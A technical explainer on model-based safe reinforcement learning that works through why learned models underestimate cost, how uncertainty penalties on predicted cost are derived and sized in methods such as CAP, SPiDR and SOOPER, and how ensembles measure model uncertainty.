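# Uncertainty penalties on predicted cost in model-based safe reinforcement learning: how they are built, sized and tuned

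## Why can a plan that looks safe in a learned model break its cost limit in reality?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from states, and the agent tries to find one with a high total reward. In model-based RL the agent also fits a model to its experience, usually to predict the next state, and tries out actions in that model before acting in the world. It then needs fewer real trials, which take time on a physical robot and sometimes damage it.

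Safe RL adds another number, the cost, which records unsafe behaviour step by step. The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ C.

Here r is the reward, c the cost, C the cost limit, and γ a discount factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The expectation E is over the randomness in the environment and in the policy. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost is at most C. The cost has its own constraint because, if it were simply subtracted from the reward, enough reward could offset any amount of harm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also makes this point.

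The example throughout is HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, which Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) used in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Its state has 17 numbers and its action has six. The reward is the forward speed v minus a small penalty for effort, and the cost is |v|, so running faster forward raises both the reward and the cost. The limit is 152, half the average speed of an expert agent trained without the constraint.

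The basic model-based loop has four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the transitions on record (at the start, these come from random actions).
2. Search inside the model for the policy or plan with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted total cost is at most C.
3. Run it in the real environment.
4. Add the new data to the record and go back to step 1.

Ma and colleagues searched for plans with the constrained cross-entropy method. On HalfCheetah, it draws 500 random action sequences, each 30 steps long, and computes the predicted reward and cost of each. If at least 50 sequences meet the cost limit, it keeps the 50 of them with the highest reward; otherwise it keeps the 50 sequences with the lowest cost. It then fits a distribution to the sequences it kept and draws new ones from it. After five rounds, it uses the average of the final distribution as the plan.

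A plan that meets the limit in step 2 is guaranteed to meet it in step 3 only if the model is exact. A learned model has errors, so the real cost can exceed C even when the predicted cost is below it.

### Why the errors do not average out

A model that is right on average can still do harm. Its overestimates and underestimates cancel across all possible plans, but the agent runs only the plan its search selects.

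Suppose the robot has five fast plans, each with a true cost of 160, which is over the limit of 152, and one slower plan with a true cost of 140. Suppose also that the model predicts reward correctly and errs only in cost.

| Plan | True cost | Error of the prediction | Predicted cost | Within the limit of 152? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | 160 | +6 | 166 | no |
| B (fast) | 160 | −3 | 157 | no |
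| C (fast) | 160 | −14 | 146 | yes |
| D (fast) | 160 | +9 | 169 | no |
| E (fast) | 160 | +2 | 162 | no |
| F (slow) | 140 | 0 | 140 | yes |

The model's errors on the fast plans add up to zero, but a fast plan can pass the test only if the model greatly underestimates its cost. Plan C passes and earns more reward than F, so the planner picks C, and the robot then runs at 160.

Considering more candidate plans makes this worse. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, a single plan with a true cost of 160 has a 21% chance of a prediction at or below 152. With ten such plans and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 91%, and with 500 it is nearly 100%. Predictions for the plans that pass are too low by 13.7 on average.

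Decision analysts call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their main figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. When several options have the same true value and an analyst picks the one with the best noisy estimate, that estimate is too good by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. For the robot, the lowest of ten predictions would be about 15 below the true cost.

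The general proof takes only a line. Let p be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and q the plan with the lowest true cost. Then

true(p) − predicted(p) ≥ true(q) − predicted(p) ≥ true(q) − predicted(q).

The left inequality holds because no plan has a lower real cost than q, and the right one holds because no plan has a lower predicted cost than p. If the predictions are unbiased, the last difference is zero on average, so the real cost of the chosen plan is on average at least as high as its predicted cost.

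The bias is largest when the true costs are equal. For three options, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their 2006 paper gives a bias of 0.54 standard deviations when neighbouring true values differ by one standard deviation, and 0.07 when they differ by three. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.00, so the bias shrinks more slowly than it first appeared to. Shared errors also reduce the bias from selection. If every prediction is too low by the same amount, picking the lowest adds no further bias, although the shared error itself remains. Plans that pass through the same states in a learned model probably share some of their error, so the independent draws above somewhat overstate the bias from selection.

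Other features of learned models have the opposite effect. The training data come from earlier policies, but the planner queries the model wherever its new plan leads. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, traces model exploitation to this mismatch. Exploitation means that an optimiser settles on a plan that looks better than it is because the model is wrong. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) warns that errors also build up over a long plan, even when each one-step prediction is good.

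Good accuracy on test data does not solve this problem either. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment rule could beat a random one. The standard model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. Their theoretical examples show that such false gains can occur even with an accurate, well-calibrated model, randomised data and a separate evaluation sample. One cause is regularisation, the standard guard against overfitting, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce. They studied one-off decisions rather than plans over time, but the same mechanism looks harmful for safe RL, because pulling cost estimates towards zero makes plans look safer where the agent has little experience.

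A formal result suggests that better models alone will not remove the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some two policies rank in opposite order in the model and in reality. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, then every model whose ranking differs from the true one is exploitable, except in degenerate cases where all policies score the same. The theorem is about reward, but it holds for any reward function, including negative cost. It does not show that the reversals are dangerous, because a reversal between two policies of almost equal cost also counts.

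### How much this matters in practice

Ma and colleagues ran the basic loop on HalfCheetah for 100 episodes with no correction for model error. The real cost averaged 198.1 over the last ten episodes, about 30% above the limit, and 80 of the 100 episodes violated the limit. A model-based planner with no constraint finished at a cost of 344.0, with 78.7 violations. The constraint slowed the robot a good deal but prevented essentially no violations.

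Some of that overshoot may not come from selection, because the planner looks only 30 steps ahead in an episode of 1,000 and uses its fallback rule when too few candidates pass. Their gridworld experiment is cleaner because its 100 random worlds of 8 by 8 squares are small enough for a linear program to find the best policy in the model exactly. Without a correction, about 10 of the 30 policies in a training run broke the limit on average. The final policies had an average cost of 0.0965 against a limit of 0.1, so the loop reaches an acceptable policy once it has enough data, but safe RL is often concerned with the violations that happen before then.

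However, short simulated runs may leave a policy little room to exploit the model's errors. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) compares a trained policy's returns (total rewards) in the model and in reality on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and finds them highly correlated. *Dream-MPC* (2026) finds only small gaps between predicted and real return on a task called Acrobot Swingup, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and credits the short planning horizon and a fresh plan at every step. Both results are good reasons to keep horizons short, but each comparison covers one task and measures reward, where a small error means a slightly worse score. When a planner works right up to a cost limit, even a small underestimate of cost causes a violation.

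### Two kinds of uncertainty

If the planner drifts towards regions where the model is wrong, an obvious remedy is to estimate where the model might be wrong and penalise plans that go there. This requires choosing carefully which kind of uncertainty to penalise.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. In the gridworld, each move has a 20% chance of a slip in a random direction. More data helps the agent estimate that probability more precisely but does not make slips less likely. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, as when the agent has never run with this gait and does not know what will happen. It shrinks as the agent collects data, though *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) cautions that no realistic amount of data removes it completely.

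For the constraint J_c(π) ≤ C, epistemic uncertainty is the main concern because the expected cost J_c doesn't account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. J_c already averages over slips, so a model that has learned the correct slip rate predicts the expected cost correctly, although a single episode can still exceed C by chance under a feasible policy.

Neural networks can represent both kinds of uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) uses networks that each output a probability distribution over the next state, and the spread of that distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty. Ma and colleagues adopted this design for HalfCheetah. Epistemic uncertainty requires an ensemble of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights or from resampled data. The networks tend to agree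 where data are plentiful but can disagree where data are scarce, so disagreement is a warning that the model may have too little data to predict well.

### The inflated cost

Let u(s,a) be an uncertainty estimate, a number that stands for the model's possible error at state s and action a. The remedy replaces the predicted cost in step 2 of the loop with the inflated cost

c(s,a) + κu(s,a),

where κ ≥ 0 is the penalty coefficient. The planner then maximises predicted reward subject to a limit of C on the total inflated cost. The limit itself does not move. With a large enough penalty, a plan that meets it in the model provably meets it in reality too.

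Suppose the uncertainty along the robot's plan C adds up to 10, because C uses an unfamiliar gait, and the uncertainty along plan F adds up to only 3. With κ = 1, the inflated cost is 156 for C and 143 for F, so the planner rejects C and the robot runs safely at a cost of 140. With κ = 0.5, the inflated cost of C is only 151, so the planner accepts C and the robot breaks its cost limit. With κ = 5, the inflated cost of F rises to 155, so the planner rejects F too and has no plan left.

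We still have to decide how large κ should be and what to use for u. The example assumed that u is large where the error is large. If the networks in the ensemble had all made the same mistake about plan C, and its uncertainty had been only 2, the plan would have passed with κ = 1, at a penalized cost of 148.

### Where the penalty comes from

The idea predates its use in CMDPs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car to avoid obstacles. Their network produced a score, which they raised by a user-chosen multiple of its standard deviation and then converted into a collision probability with a logistic function. Because the collision cost grew with the square of the speed, the vehicles moved slowly where the network's predictions were uncertain, and their early crashes were slow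 enough to do little damage.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies the penalty to reward, training the policy on r(s,a) − κu(s,a). It addresses offline RL, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot correct the model with new trials. Ma and colleagues (AAAI 2022) extended the analysis to cost in a CMDP, for an agent that keeps collecting data. Their method, Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), also adjusts κ after each episode according to the real cost.

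Later methods use the same formula for other purposes. *SPiDR* (2025) uses it to move policies safely from simulators to real robots, with a penalty based on the disagreement among simulators with randomly varied physics. Wendl and colleagues use an inflated cost to decide when, during an episode, a robot must stop exploring and switch to a cautious policy that it had from the start.

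## What does inflating the predicted cost guarantee, and how large must the penalty be?

If the penalty at every state and action is at least as large as the harm that the model's error there can do, then every policy that meets the limit on inflated cost inside the model also meets the limit C in reality. The proof is short, but the penalty it requires can be very large. In the gridworld of Ma and colleagues, it is more than a thousand times the cost limit.

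### How one-step errors become a cost overrun

T(s,a) is the real probability distribution over the next state after action a in state s, and T̂(s,a) is the model's estimate of it. For a fixed policy π, J_c(π) is the real expected total cost and Ĵ_c(π) is the predicted total cost. The proof also uses the cost value V(s), the expected discounted total cost of starting in state s and following π in the real environment.

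Let Hⱼ be the expected total cost of an episode whose first j transitions come from the model and whose later ones come from the real environment. With j = 0 the whole episode is real, so H₀ = J_c(π). As j grows, Hⱼ approaches Ĵ_c(π), because discounting makes the real part at the end count for less.

The episodes behind Hⱼ and Hⱼ₊₁ follow the same rules up to state sⱼ and action aⱼ. They differ only in the next transition, which comes from reality in Hⱼ and from the model in Hⱼ₊₁. After that, both continue in reality, where the remaining cost is V(s′) for whichever next state s′ comes up. Hence

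Hⱼ − Hⱼ₊₁ = γʲ⁺¹ Ê[Δ(sⱼ, aⱼ)].

Here Ê is the expectation over episodes in the model, and Δ(s,a) is the average of V(s′) when s′ comes from T(s,a), minus its average when s′ comes from T̂(s,a). Adding up these equations for all j cancels every intermediate term (hence the name "telescoping lemma") and leaves

J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π) = Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ Δ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

This equation is exact, and it shows which model errors matter. If the model confuses two states, but the policy would incur the same future cost from either, Δ is zero and the error does no harm. If it confuses a safe state with one that leads to a thousand steps of damage, a small error in probability makes Δ large.

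The planner can simulate the states and actions in this sum, because they come from the model. It can't compute Δ, which depends on the real transitions and the real cost value, so the proof replaces Δ with an upper bound.

### From the error to a penalty

To bound Δ, choose a set F of functions of the state and define

d_F(s,a) = the largest value, over all f in F, of | E f(s′) under T̂(s,a) − E f(s′) under T(s,a) |.

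This is an integral probability metric, a distance between two distributions that looks for the function whose average differs most between them. Now assume that for every policy, V equals some number β times a function in F. Then Δ(s,a) is at most β d_F(s,a), and the exact equation becomes the cost simulation lemma:

J_c(π) ≤ Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ,aₜ) + γβ d_F(sₜ,aₜ) ) ].

The right-hand side is an inflated cost with penalty coefficient κ = γβ. If the planner has an uncertainty estimate u(s,a) that is at least d_F(s,a) everywhere, and it keeps the total of c + γβu at or below C in the model, then the real expected cost is at most C as well. (The first line of the published proof drops a factor of 1/(1−γ) from one side, but the lemma itself is correct.)

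The word "everywhere" matters because the bound holds for all policies at once, including the one the planner picks, however extensively it searched. This solves the selection problem from the previous section.

When the number of states is finite, Ma and colleagues take F to be all functions with values between −1 and 1. If the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, then V lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so β = 1/(1−γ) works for every policy. At γ = 0.99, β is 100 and γβ is 99.

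Their proof then equates d_F with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But d_F is twice that distance. The function that maximises the difference in expected value is +1 wherever T̂ gives the higher probability and −1 elsewhere, so d_F is the sum of the absolute differences in probability (the L1 distance), and total variation is half of that sum.

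The slip is harmless for costs between 0 and 1. Subtracting a constant from V doesn't change the difference between its two averages, so we can subtract the midpoint, 1/(2(1−γ)). The absolute value of the result is at most 1/(2(1−γ)), which halves the β we need and makes up for the missing factor of 2. The penalty γu/(1−γ) is therefore sufficient if u bounds the total variation distance. If costs could run from −1 to 1, the midpoint would already be zero, so subtracting it wouldn't help and the penalty would have to double.

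### A case where the bound is exact

A three-state example from *SPiDR* shows that the factor of 99 can be necessary. From the start state, the agent moves to one of two states and stays there. One gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total cost of ending up in the costly state is 99.

Suppose the model gives action 1 a 51% chance of leading to the costly state and action 2 a 50% chance, while the real chances are 52% and 51%. Let the limit be 50.49.

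| Action | Predicted cost | Penalty (99 × 0.01) | Inflated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.49 | 0.99 | 51.48 | 51.48 |
| 2 | 49.50 | 0.99 | 50.49 | 50.49 |

Without a penalty, both actions have predicted costs within the limit, so the planner takes action 1 for its higher reward and breaks the limit. With the penalty, it takes action 2, which is safe. The inflated cost equals the real cost for both actions, so the bound is tight here. With any smaller coefficient, the inflated cost of action 1 would fall below its real cost, and a limit between the two would let this unsafe action through. A one-percentage-point error in one transition probability raised the total cost by almost one unit because the agent could never leave the costly state.

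Most environments are less severe. If the agent soon recovers from a bad transition, V varies little between states and a much smaller β would be enough. But the theorem has to cover every policy, including those that get stuck in high-cost states, and an agent that is still learning the dynamics has not yet learned which of those states it can leave.

### What the penalty costs in reward

The same lemma bounds the model's overestimates of cost by the same amount as its underestimates. If P is the total penalty along a policy's path in the model, the predicted cost is at most J_c(π) + P, and the inflated cost is at most J_c(π) + 2P. A policy whose real cost is at least 2P below C therefore always passes the test. Policies closer to the limit may fail it, and they often have the highest reward, as on HalfCheetah.

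As data accumulate, P should shrink and the planner should be able to choose these policies again. However, u shrinks only where the agent collects data. If the penalty keeps the agent away from some region, the agent never collects the data that would lower the penalty there. The safety guarantee still holds, but it does not ensure that the agent will ever find a good policy.

### How much error can remain after n samples

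The lemma is useful only if we can compute a u that bounds the unknown error. With finitely many states and actions, the natural model counts transitions: if action a in state s led to s′ in 12 of 40 trials, the model gives that transition a probability of 0.3. Theorem 4.3 of Ma and colleagues sets

u(s,a) = √( |S| / (8n(s,a)) · ln(4|S||A|/δ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried a in s, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With probability at least 1−δ, every policy that is feasible for the inflated cost in the model is then feasible in reality.

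The proof cites a concentration bound without deriving it, so the constants deserve a check. Hoeffding's inequality gives one. For any fixed set of next states, the chance that its observed frequency in n independent trials exceeds its true probability by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Total variation is the largest such excess over all 2^|S| sets, so the chance that it reaches ε is at most 2^|S| exp(−2nε²). Allowing each of the |S||A| state-action pairs a failure probability of δ/(|S||A|) gives

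u(s,a) = √( ( |S| ln 2 + ln(|S||A|/δ) ) / (2n(s,a)) ).

For the gridworld, with 64 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, the published formula gives a value 1.7 times as large as this one, so it is valid there but somewhat larger than necessary. For very small problems, the published value is too small. With two states, four actions, δ = 0.001 and both next states equally likely, the chance that at least one error exceeds the published u is about 1%, ten times the stated limit.

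Theorem 4.3 covers one round of planning. Corollary 4.4 extends it to a training run of K rounds with a union bound, which uses the fact that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the individual chances. If each round fails with probability at most δ/K, the whole run fails with probability at most δ. In the formula, ln(4|S||A|/δ) becomes ln(4K|S||A|/δ). Because K is inside a logarithm, covering 30 rounds instead of one raises the gridworld's u by only 17%.

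This step has a gap. The concentration bound holds for a fixed number of trials, but the counts in training are random because the agent chooses where to go based on earlier outcomes. The standard fix is to require the bound to hold for every count that could occur. The gridworld run collects 15,000 samples, so this replaces the corollary's ln 30 with ln 15,000, again a modest increase.

Several conditions limit what the corollary promises:

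- It treats the cost function as known and covers errors in the transitions only. On HalfCheetah, CAP also learns the cost with a neural network, whose errors need a penalty of their own.
- Like the constraint itself, it concerns expected cost, not single episodes.
- It doesn't cover the random actions that collect the first data.
- It applies to solutions of the inflated problem, and the inflated problem may have none.

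In the gridworld, the last of these is decisive.

### The size of the penalty in the gridworld

The gridworld has 64 × 4 = 256 state-action pairs. Training lasts 30 rounds of 500 samples each, so an even spread would give each pair about 59 samples by the end. With δ = 0.1, the corollary's u is then

√( 64 / (8 × 59) × ln(4 × 30 × 64 × 4 / 0.1) ) ≈ 1.3.

Total variation can never exceed 1, so even after the whole training run, the bound on the model's error is weaker than what we knew before collecting any data. Multiplying the bound by γβ = 99 gives a penalty of about 130 per step, although the real cost of a step is at most 1.

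Ma and colleagues don't specify whether the limit of 0.1 applies to the discounted total cost or to the average per step, but only the average makes sense. Each cost in the gridworld is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is drawn from a Beta(1,3) distribution, which has a mean of 0.25. A discounted total of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 would require an average cost of 0.001 per step. Even if the probability were drawn separately for each of the 256 pairs, the lowest would typically be about 0.0013, still above 0.001. The final policies in the experiment have costs just under 0.1, which fits a per-step limit. Expressed as discounted totals, the limit is C = 10 and a penalty of 130 per step is 13,000.

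The penalty falls with the square root of the number of samples, which is slow:

| Samples per state-action pair | u | Penalty per step (limit 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (about one round) | 7.1 | 700 |
| 59 (all 30 rounds) | 1.3 | 130 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.010 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.0010 | 0.1 |

Even with 100 million samples per pair, or about 25 billion in total, the penalty alone uses up the whole cost limit. The tighter Hoeffding bound lowers the number of samples at which this happens to about 27 million per pair, which is still very large.

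Uneven sampling would not make the guarantee useful. An agent that keeps to a few squares collects more data about them, but even if all 15,000 samples came from a single pair, the penalty there would be about 8 per step, 80 times the limit. With β = 100, the problem that the corollary covers therefore has no solution in any of the 30 rounds. The corollary's guarantee that all solutions are safe remains true, but there are no solutions for it to apply to.

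A smaller β could still leave the penalty far above the limit. If we knew that one bad transition could add at most one unit to the total cost, we could set β = 1, but with 59 samples per pair the penalty would still be 1.3 per step, thirteen times the limit.

### The experiments use a different penalty

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the proven penalty can leave the planner without any feasible policy. In their gridworld experiments, they replace it with κ/√n(s,a) and treat κ as a free parameter, testing fixed values of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The proven penalty has the same form, with a coefficient of about 995.

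It isn't entirely clear from the paper whether the factor γβ still multiplies κ/√n in these runs, but the reported costs suggest that it doesn't. With κ = 0.1 and 59 samples per pair, κ/√n is 0.013, and the final policies had an average cost of 0.089, which is below the limit by about that amount. Even if the factor did apply, the proven value of κ would be about 10, a hundred times the largest fixed value tested. Tuning κ during training can't bring it near the proven value, because a κ that large would make the problem infeasible.

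So the experiments do not use the penalty that the theorem covers. The absence of violations in CAP's gridworld runs is better read as evidence that a far smaller penalty, adjusted from observed cost, was enough in those worlds. Ma and colleagues instead take it as validation of Theorem 4.3 and Corollary 4.4. The theorem does justify the form of the penalty, which should add to the cost, grow with the model's error and shrink as 1/√n, but it gives no usable value for κ.

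### Continuous states: the Wasserstein bound

The counting argument doesn't work for a robot, because it almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Total variation is also the wrong measure for a robot. Suppose the model and the real dynamics are both deterministic, and the model's prediction of where the robot's foot lands is off by one millimetre. The predicted and real distributions then don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the same as if the prediction were off by a metre.

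*SPiDR* uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the misplaced foot, it is one millimetre. The proof follows the same steps as before, with F now the set of functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The number β becomes L_C, the Lipschitz constant of the cost value, meaning the most that V can change per unit of distance between states. Since the method trains in many simulators with different physics, the predicted cost is an average over simulators, and the bound is

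real total cost ≤ average simulated total cost + γL_C × (expected discounted sum of the Wasserstein errors).

The published per-step penalty uses the coefficient γL_C/(1−γ), but γL_C is enough for the guarantee. The larger coefficient is correct in the paper's lemma, which multiplies it by an average error per step, because the factor 1/(1−γ) turns that average into a discounted total. The algorithm puts the same coefficient inside the per-step cost, which the agent already adds up over the episode, so the factor is counted twice.

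The safety theorem still holds because a larger penalty is still safe, but too large a penalty can also rule out safe actions. In the three-state example, L_C is 100 if the two end states are one unit apart. A penalty of 0.99 is again sufficient, but the published formula gives 99, which rejects the safe action along with the unsafe one. The published experiments avoid this problem because they use a coefficient chosen by trial and error.

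Even the corrected coefficient requires a finite L_C, whose size depends on how the robot behaves. Suppose the cost changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If two episodes that start close together stay the same distance apart, their costs can differ at every step and L_C can reach 1/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. If a stable controller brings them 10% closer at each step, L_C is at most about 9. If they drift apart by 2% per step, the gap grows faster than discounting shrinks it, and this argument gives no finite bound.

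A jump in the cost will generally make V jump too, which also violates the assumption of a finite L_C. In the SPiDR experiments on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, the cost is 1 whenever a joint enters the outer quarter of its range and 0 otherwise. Two postures on either side of that threshold can be arbitrarily close together and still differ in immediate cost by 1.

The other unknown is the Wasserstein error itself, which nobody can compute from simulations alone. *SPiDR* replaces it with the variance among the simulators' predicted next states, and an appendix bounds the true error by a multiple of this variance plus some extra terms. One of these terms reflects how far reality may lie from the simulators' average, and adding simulators does not reduce it. The proof assumes that the predicted next states always have some minimum spread, so a large enough coefficient can absorb the extra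 terms, but then the penalty never falls below a certain level. The constants also depend on the number of states, which is infinite for a robot, so strictly speaking the bound applies only if the state space is divided into finitely many cells.

### A coefficient in closed form, with a safe policy to fall back on

Wendl and colleagues give an explicit coefficient for continuous states. Their method, SOOPER, uses a model that predicts the next state together with a standard deviation for each of its d components, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty estimate u(s,a) is the length of the vector of these standard deviations, and the coefficient is

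κ = M · γ/(1−γ) · (1 + √d) · b/σ.

M is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel, the function that determines how smooth the dynamics are. The calibration factor b is the number of standard deviations within which the true dynamics must lie, and σ is the standard deviation of the environment's noise.

Dividing by σ means that a noisier environment needs a smaller coefficient. A small error in the model's prediction leaves the predicted and real distributions of the next state nearly the same when the noise is large, but separates them completely when there is almost no noise. In an environment without noise, the coefficient is infinite. The noise provides the smoothing that the Wasserstein bound obtained from a continuous V, and L_C doesn't appear in the formula.

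As an illustration, suppose the state has 17 components, as on HalfCheetah, with M = 1, γ = 0.99, b = 2 and σ = 0.1. Then κ ≈ 10,000, so an uncertainty of just 0.001 adds 10 to the cost of a step. If the agent has measured the dynamics near some point n times, each standard deviation is roughly σ/√n. The noise level then cancels, and the penalty is about 4,200/√n, compared with 995/√n in the gridworld. Although the two problems differ in many ways, the proofs lead to similarly impractical penalties in both.

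An oversized penalty does less damage in SOOPER because the agent applies it to the predicted cost of a cautious fallback policy, the prior policy. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to the inflated predicted cost of taking the action and following the prior policy from then on. If the sum is below C, it takes the action. Otherwise it follows the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

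If κ is far too large, the test fails at the first step and the robot runs the prior policy. The robot stays safe but performs no better than that policy, whereas CAP's planner would have no feasible policy. Wendl and colleagues also reward the agent for visiting uncertain states and prove that its performance approaches the optimum as the uncertainty shrinks. This addresses the exploration problem that CAP's theorem does not solve.

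The proof makes strong assumptions. The noise must be Gaussian with known variance, and the kernel must suit the dynamics, with a known bound on their complexity. The model must be calibrated, meaning that with probability 1−δ the true dynamics stay within b standard deviations of the prediction at every state and action in every episode. The prior policy must satisfy the cost limit under every model that is plausible at the start. The theorem also assumes known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, although these do not appear in κ. Calibration is probably the hardest condition to check on a robot, because it must hold even at states for which there are no data.

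### How the three bounds compare

| Source | Measure of model error | Sufficient κ | What must be known | Growth with 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Total variation, bounded from counts | γ/(1−γ), for costs between 0 and 1 | Cost function, finite sets of states and actions, number of rounds | One factor |
| *SPiDR* | Wasserstein distance between simulators and reality | γL_C (published: γL_C/(1−γ)) | L_C and a bound on the gap between simulators and reality | Through L_C, often one factor; the published formula adds another |
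| Wendl and colleagues | Standard deviation of a calibrated model | M · γ/(1−γ) · (1 + √d) · b/σ | Noise level, kernel and complexity bound, calibration, safe prior policy | One factor |

The data requirement depends strongly on the factor 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which costs still count. Because the error falls only with the square root of the sample size, a coefficient ten times as large needs a hundred times as many samples to reach the same penalty. In the gridworld, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 would cut the requirement for a penalty of 0.1 from 100 million samples per pair to about 820,000. But γ also determines how much weight the constraint gives to later costs. A cost 50 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.6 when γ is 0.99 but only 0.005 when γ is 0.9, so a designer who lowers γ to shrink the penalty also stops the constraint from covering harm later in the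 episode.

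## How is the model's uncertainty measured?

The safety proofs require u(s,a) to bound the model's true error for every state and action. That error is unknown, so practical methods instead measure how often the agent has tried the action, how spread out the model's predictions are, or how much several models disagree. These measures capture different things, so two of them can rank the same pair of actions in opposite orders.

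### Counts and Gaussian processes

With finitely many states and actions, the simplest choice is the count-based u(s,a) = 1/√n(s,a) from the gridworld experiments. It measures only epistemic uncertainty. A slippery square and a dry one get the same u after the same number of visits, although the agent learns the dry one faster because a transition that never varies is known after one trial.

A Gaussian process does something similar for continuous states. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel k(z,z′) sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, where an input z is a state together with an action. Once the model has data, its variance at a new input is

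σ²(z) = k(z,z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k(z).

Here k(z) lists the kernel values between z and each recorded input, K holds the kernel values among the recorded inputs, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) fit one such process to each component of the next state and define u as the length of the vector of standard deviations.

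If all n observations lie exactly at z and k(z,z) = 1, the formula reduces to counting observations. K is then a matrix of ones, the variance is σ_w²/(n + σ_w²), and the standard deviation is close to σ_w/√n. More generally, the kernel lets each observation reduce the uncertainty at nearby inputs too, so for a robot that has run at 1.4 metres per second, u is also fairly small at 1.5.

The formula for σ uses where the agent has been but not the next states recorded there, so if the kernel is fixed, even a string of badly wrong predictions leaves σ unchanged. Computing σ exactly also takes a lot of compute as data accumulates, because K has a row for every recorded transition and a HalfCheetah run produces 100,000 of them. Researchers therefore usually use neural networks for larger problems.

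### Three estimates from several models

In the ensembles that Ma and colleagues use for HalfCheetah, each of five networks outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for every component of the next state. Their uncertainty estimate, which they took from MOPO, is the largest predicted spread:

u(s,a) = maxᵢ ‖σᵢ(s,a)‖.

A network learns its predicted spread σᵢ by minimising the average of ln σᵢ + e²/(2σᵢ²), up to a constant, where e is the prediction error. This average is lowest when σᵢ² equals the average of e². The predicted spread therefore includes all the error in the predicted mean on the training data, whether it comes from the environment's randomness or the network's own misfit. More data reduces the misfit but not the randomness.

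HalfCheetah's simulated physics is deterministic, so only the misfit remains there and the choice does little harm. In a noisy environment, however, the penalty would remain even after the model had learned the dynamics perfectly, and it could permanently block plans whose expected cost is within the limit. It is also unclear why this u should be large far from the data, since the loss doesn't constrain σ where there are no transitions. Taking the maximum over five networks probably helps, because each network extrapolates differently and one large value is enough to make u large.

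For their image-based racing task, Ma and colleagues use disagreement instead. The underlying model, PlaNet, compresses camera images into a hidden state and predicts how that state evolves, but it is a single model with nothing to disagree with. They therefore train five small additional networks on resampled data. Each predicts the next hidden state, and

u(s,a) = variance of the means μ₁, …, μ₅.

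This estimate measures epistemic uncertainty and excludes environmental noise, because with enough data all five networks learn the same mean. Wendl and colleagues also use disagreement between networks, but take its standard deviation rather than its variance.

*SPiDR* replaces the networks with n simulators whose physical parameters, such as masses and motor strengths, are drawn at random. Each simulator produces one next state, and *SPiDR* adds up the variances of the components:

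u(s,a) = Σⱼ Var(s₁ⱼ, …, sₙⱼ).

Because these are sampled states, not means, the law of total variance implies that, with many samples, u equals the variance between the simulators' means plus the average variance within each simulator. The within-simulator term is aleatoric and is zero if every simulator is deterministic. The between-simulator term is uncertainty about physical parameters. Unlike an ensemble's disagreement, it does not shrink during training, because the method collects no real data and the designer sets the parameter ranges in advance.

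### The same ensemble can rank two actions both ways

Suppose five networks predict the running robot's speed after the next step, in metres per second. For action A, a familiar stride on rough ground, they predict means of 1.48, 1.49, 1.50, 1.51 and 1.52, each with a standard deviation of 0.30. For action B, a new gait on smooth ground, they predict means of 1.10, 1.40, 1.50, 1.70 and 1.80, each with a standard deviation of 0.08. The means average 1.50 for both actions.

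| Estimate of u | Action A | Action B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.08 | A |
| Variance of the means | 0.0002 | 0.060 | B |
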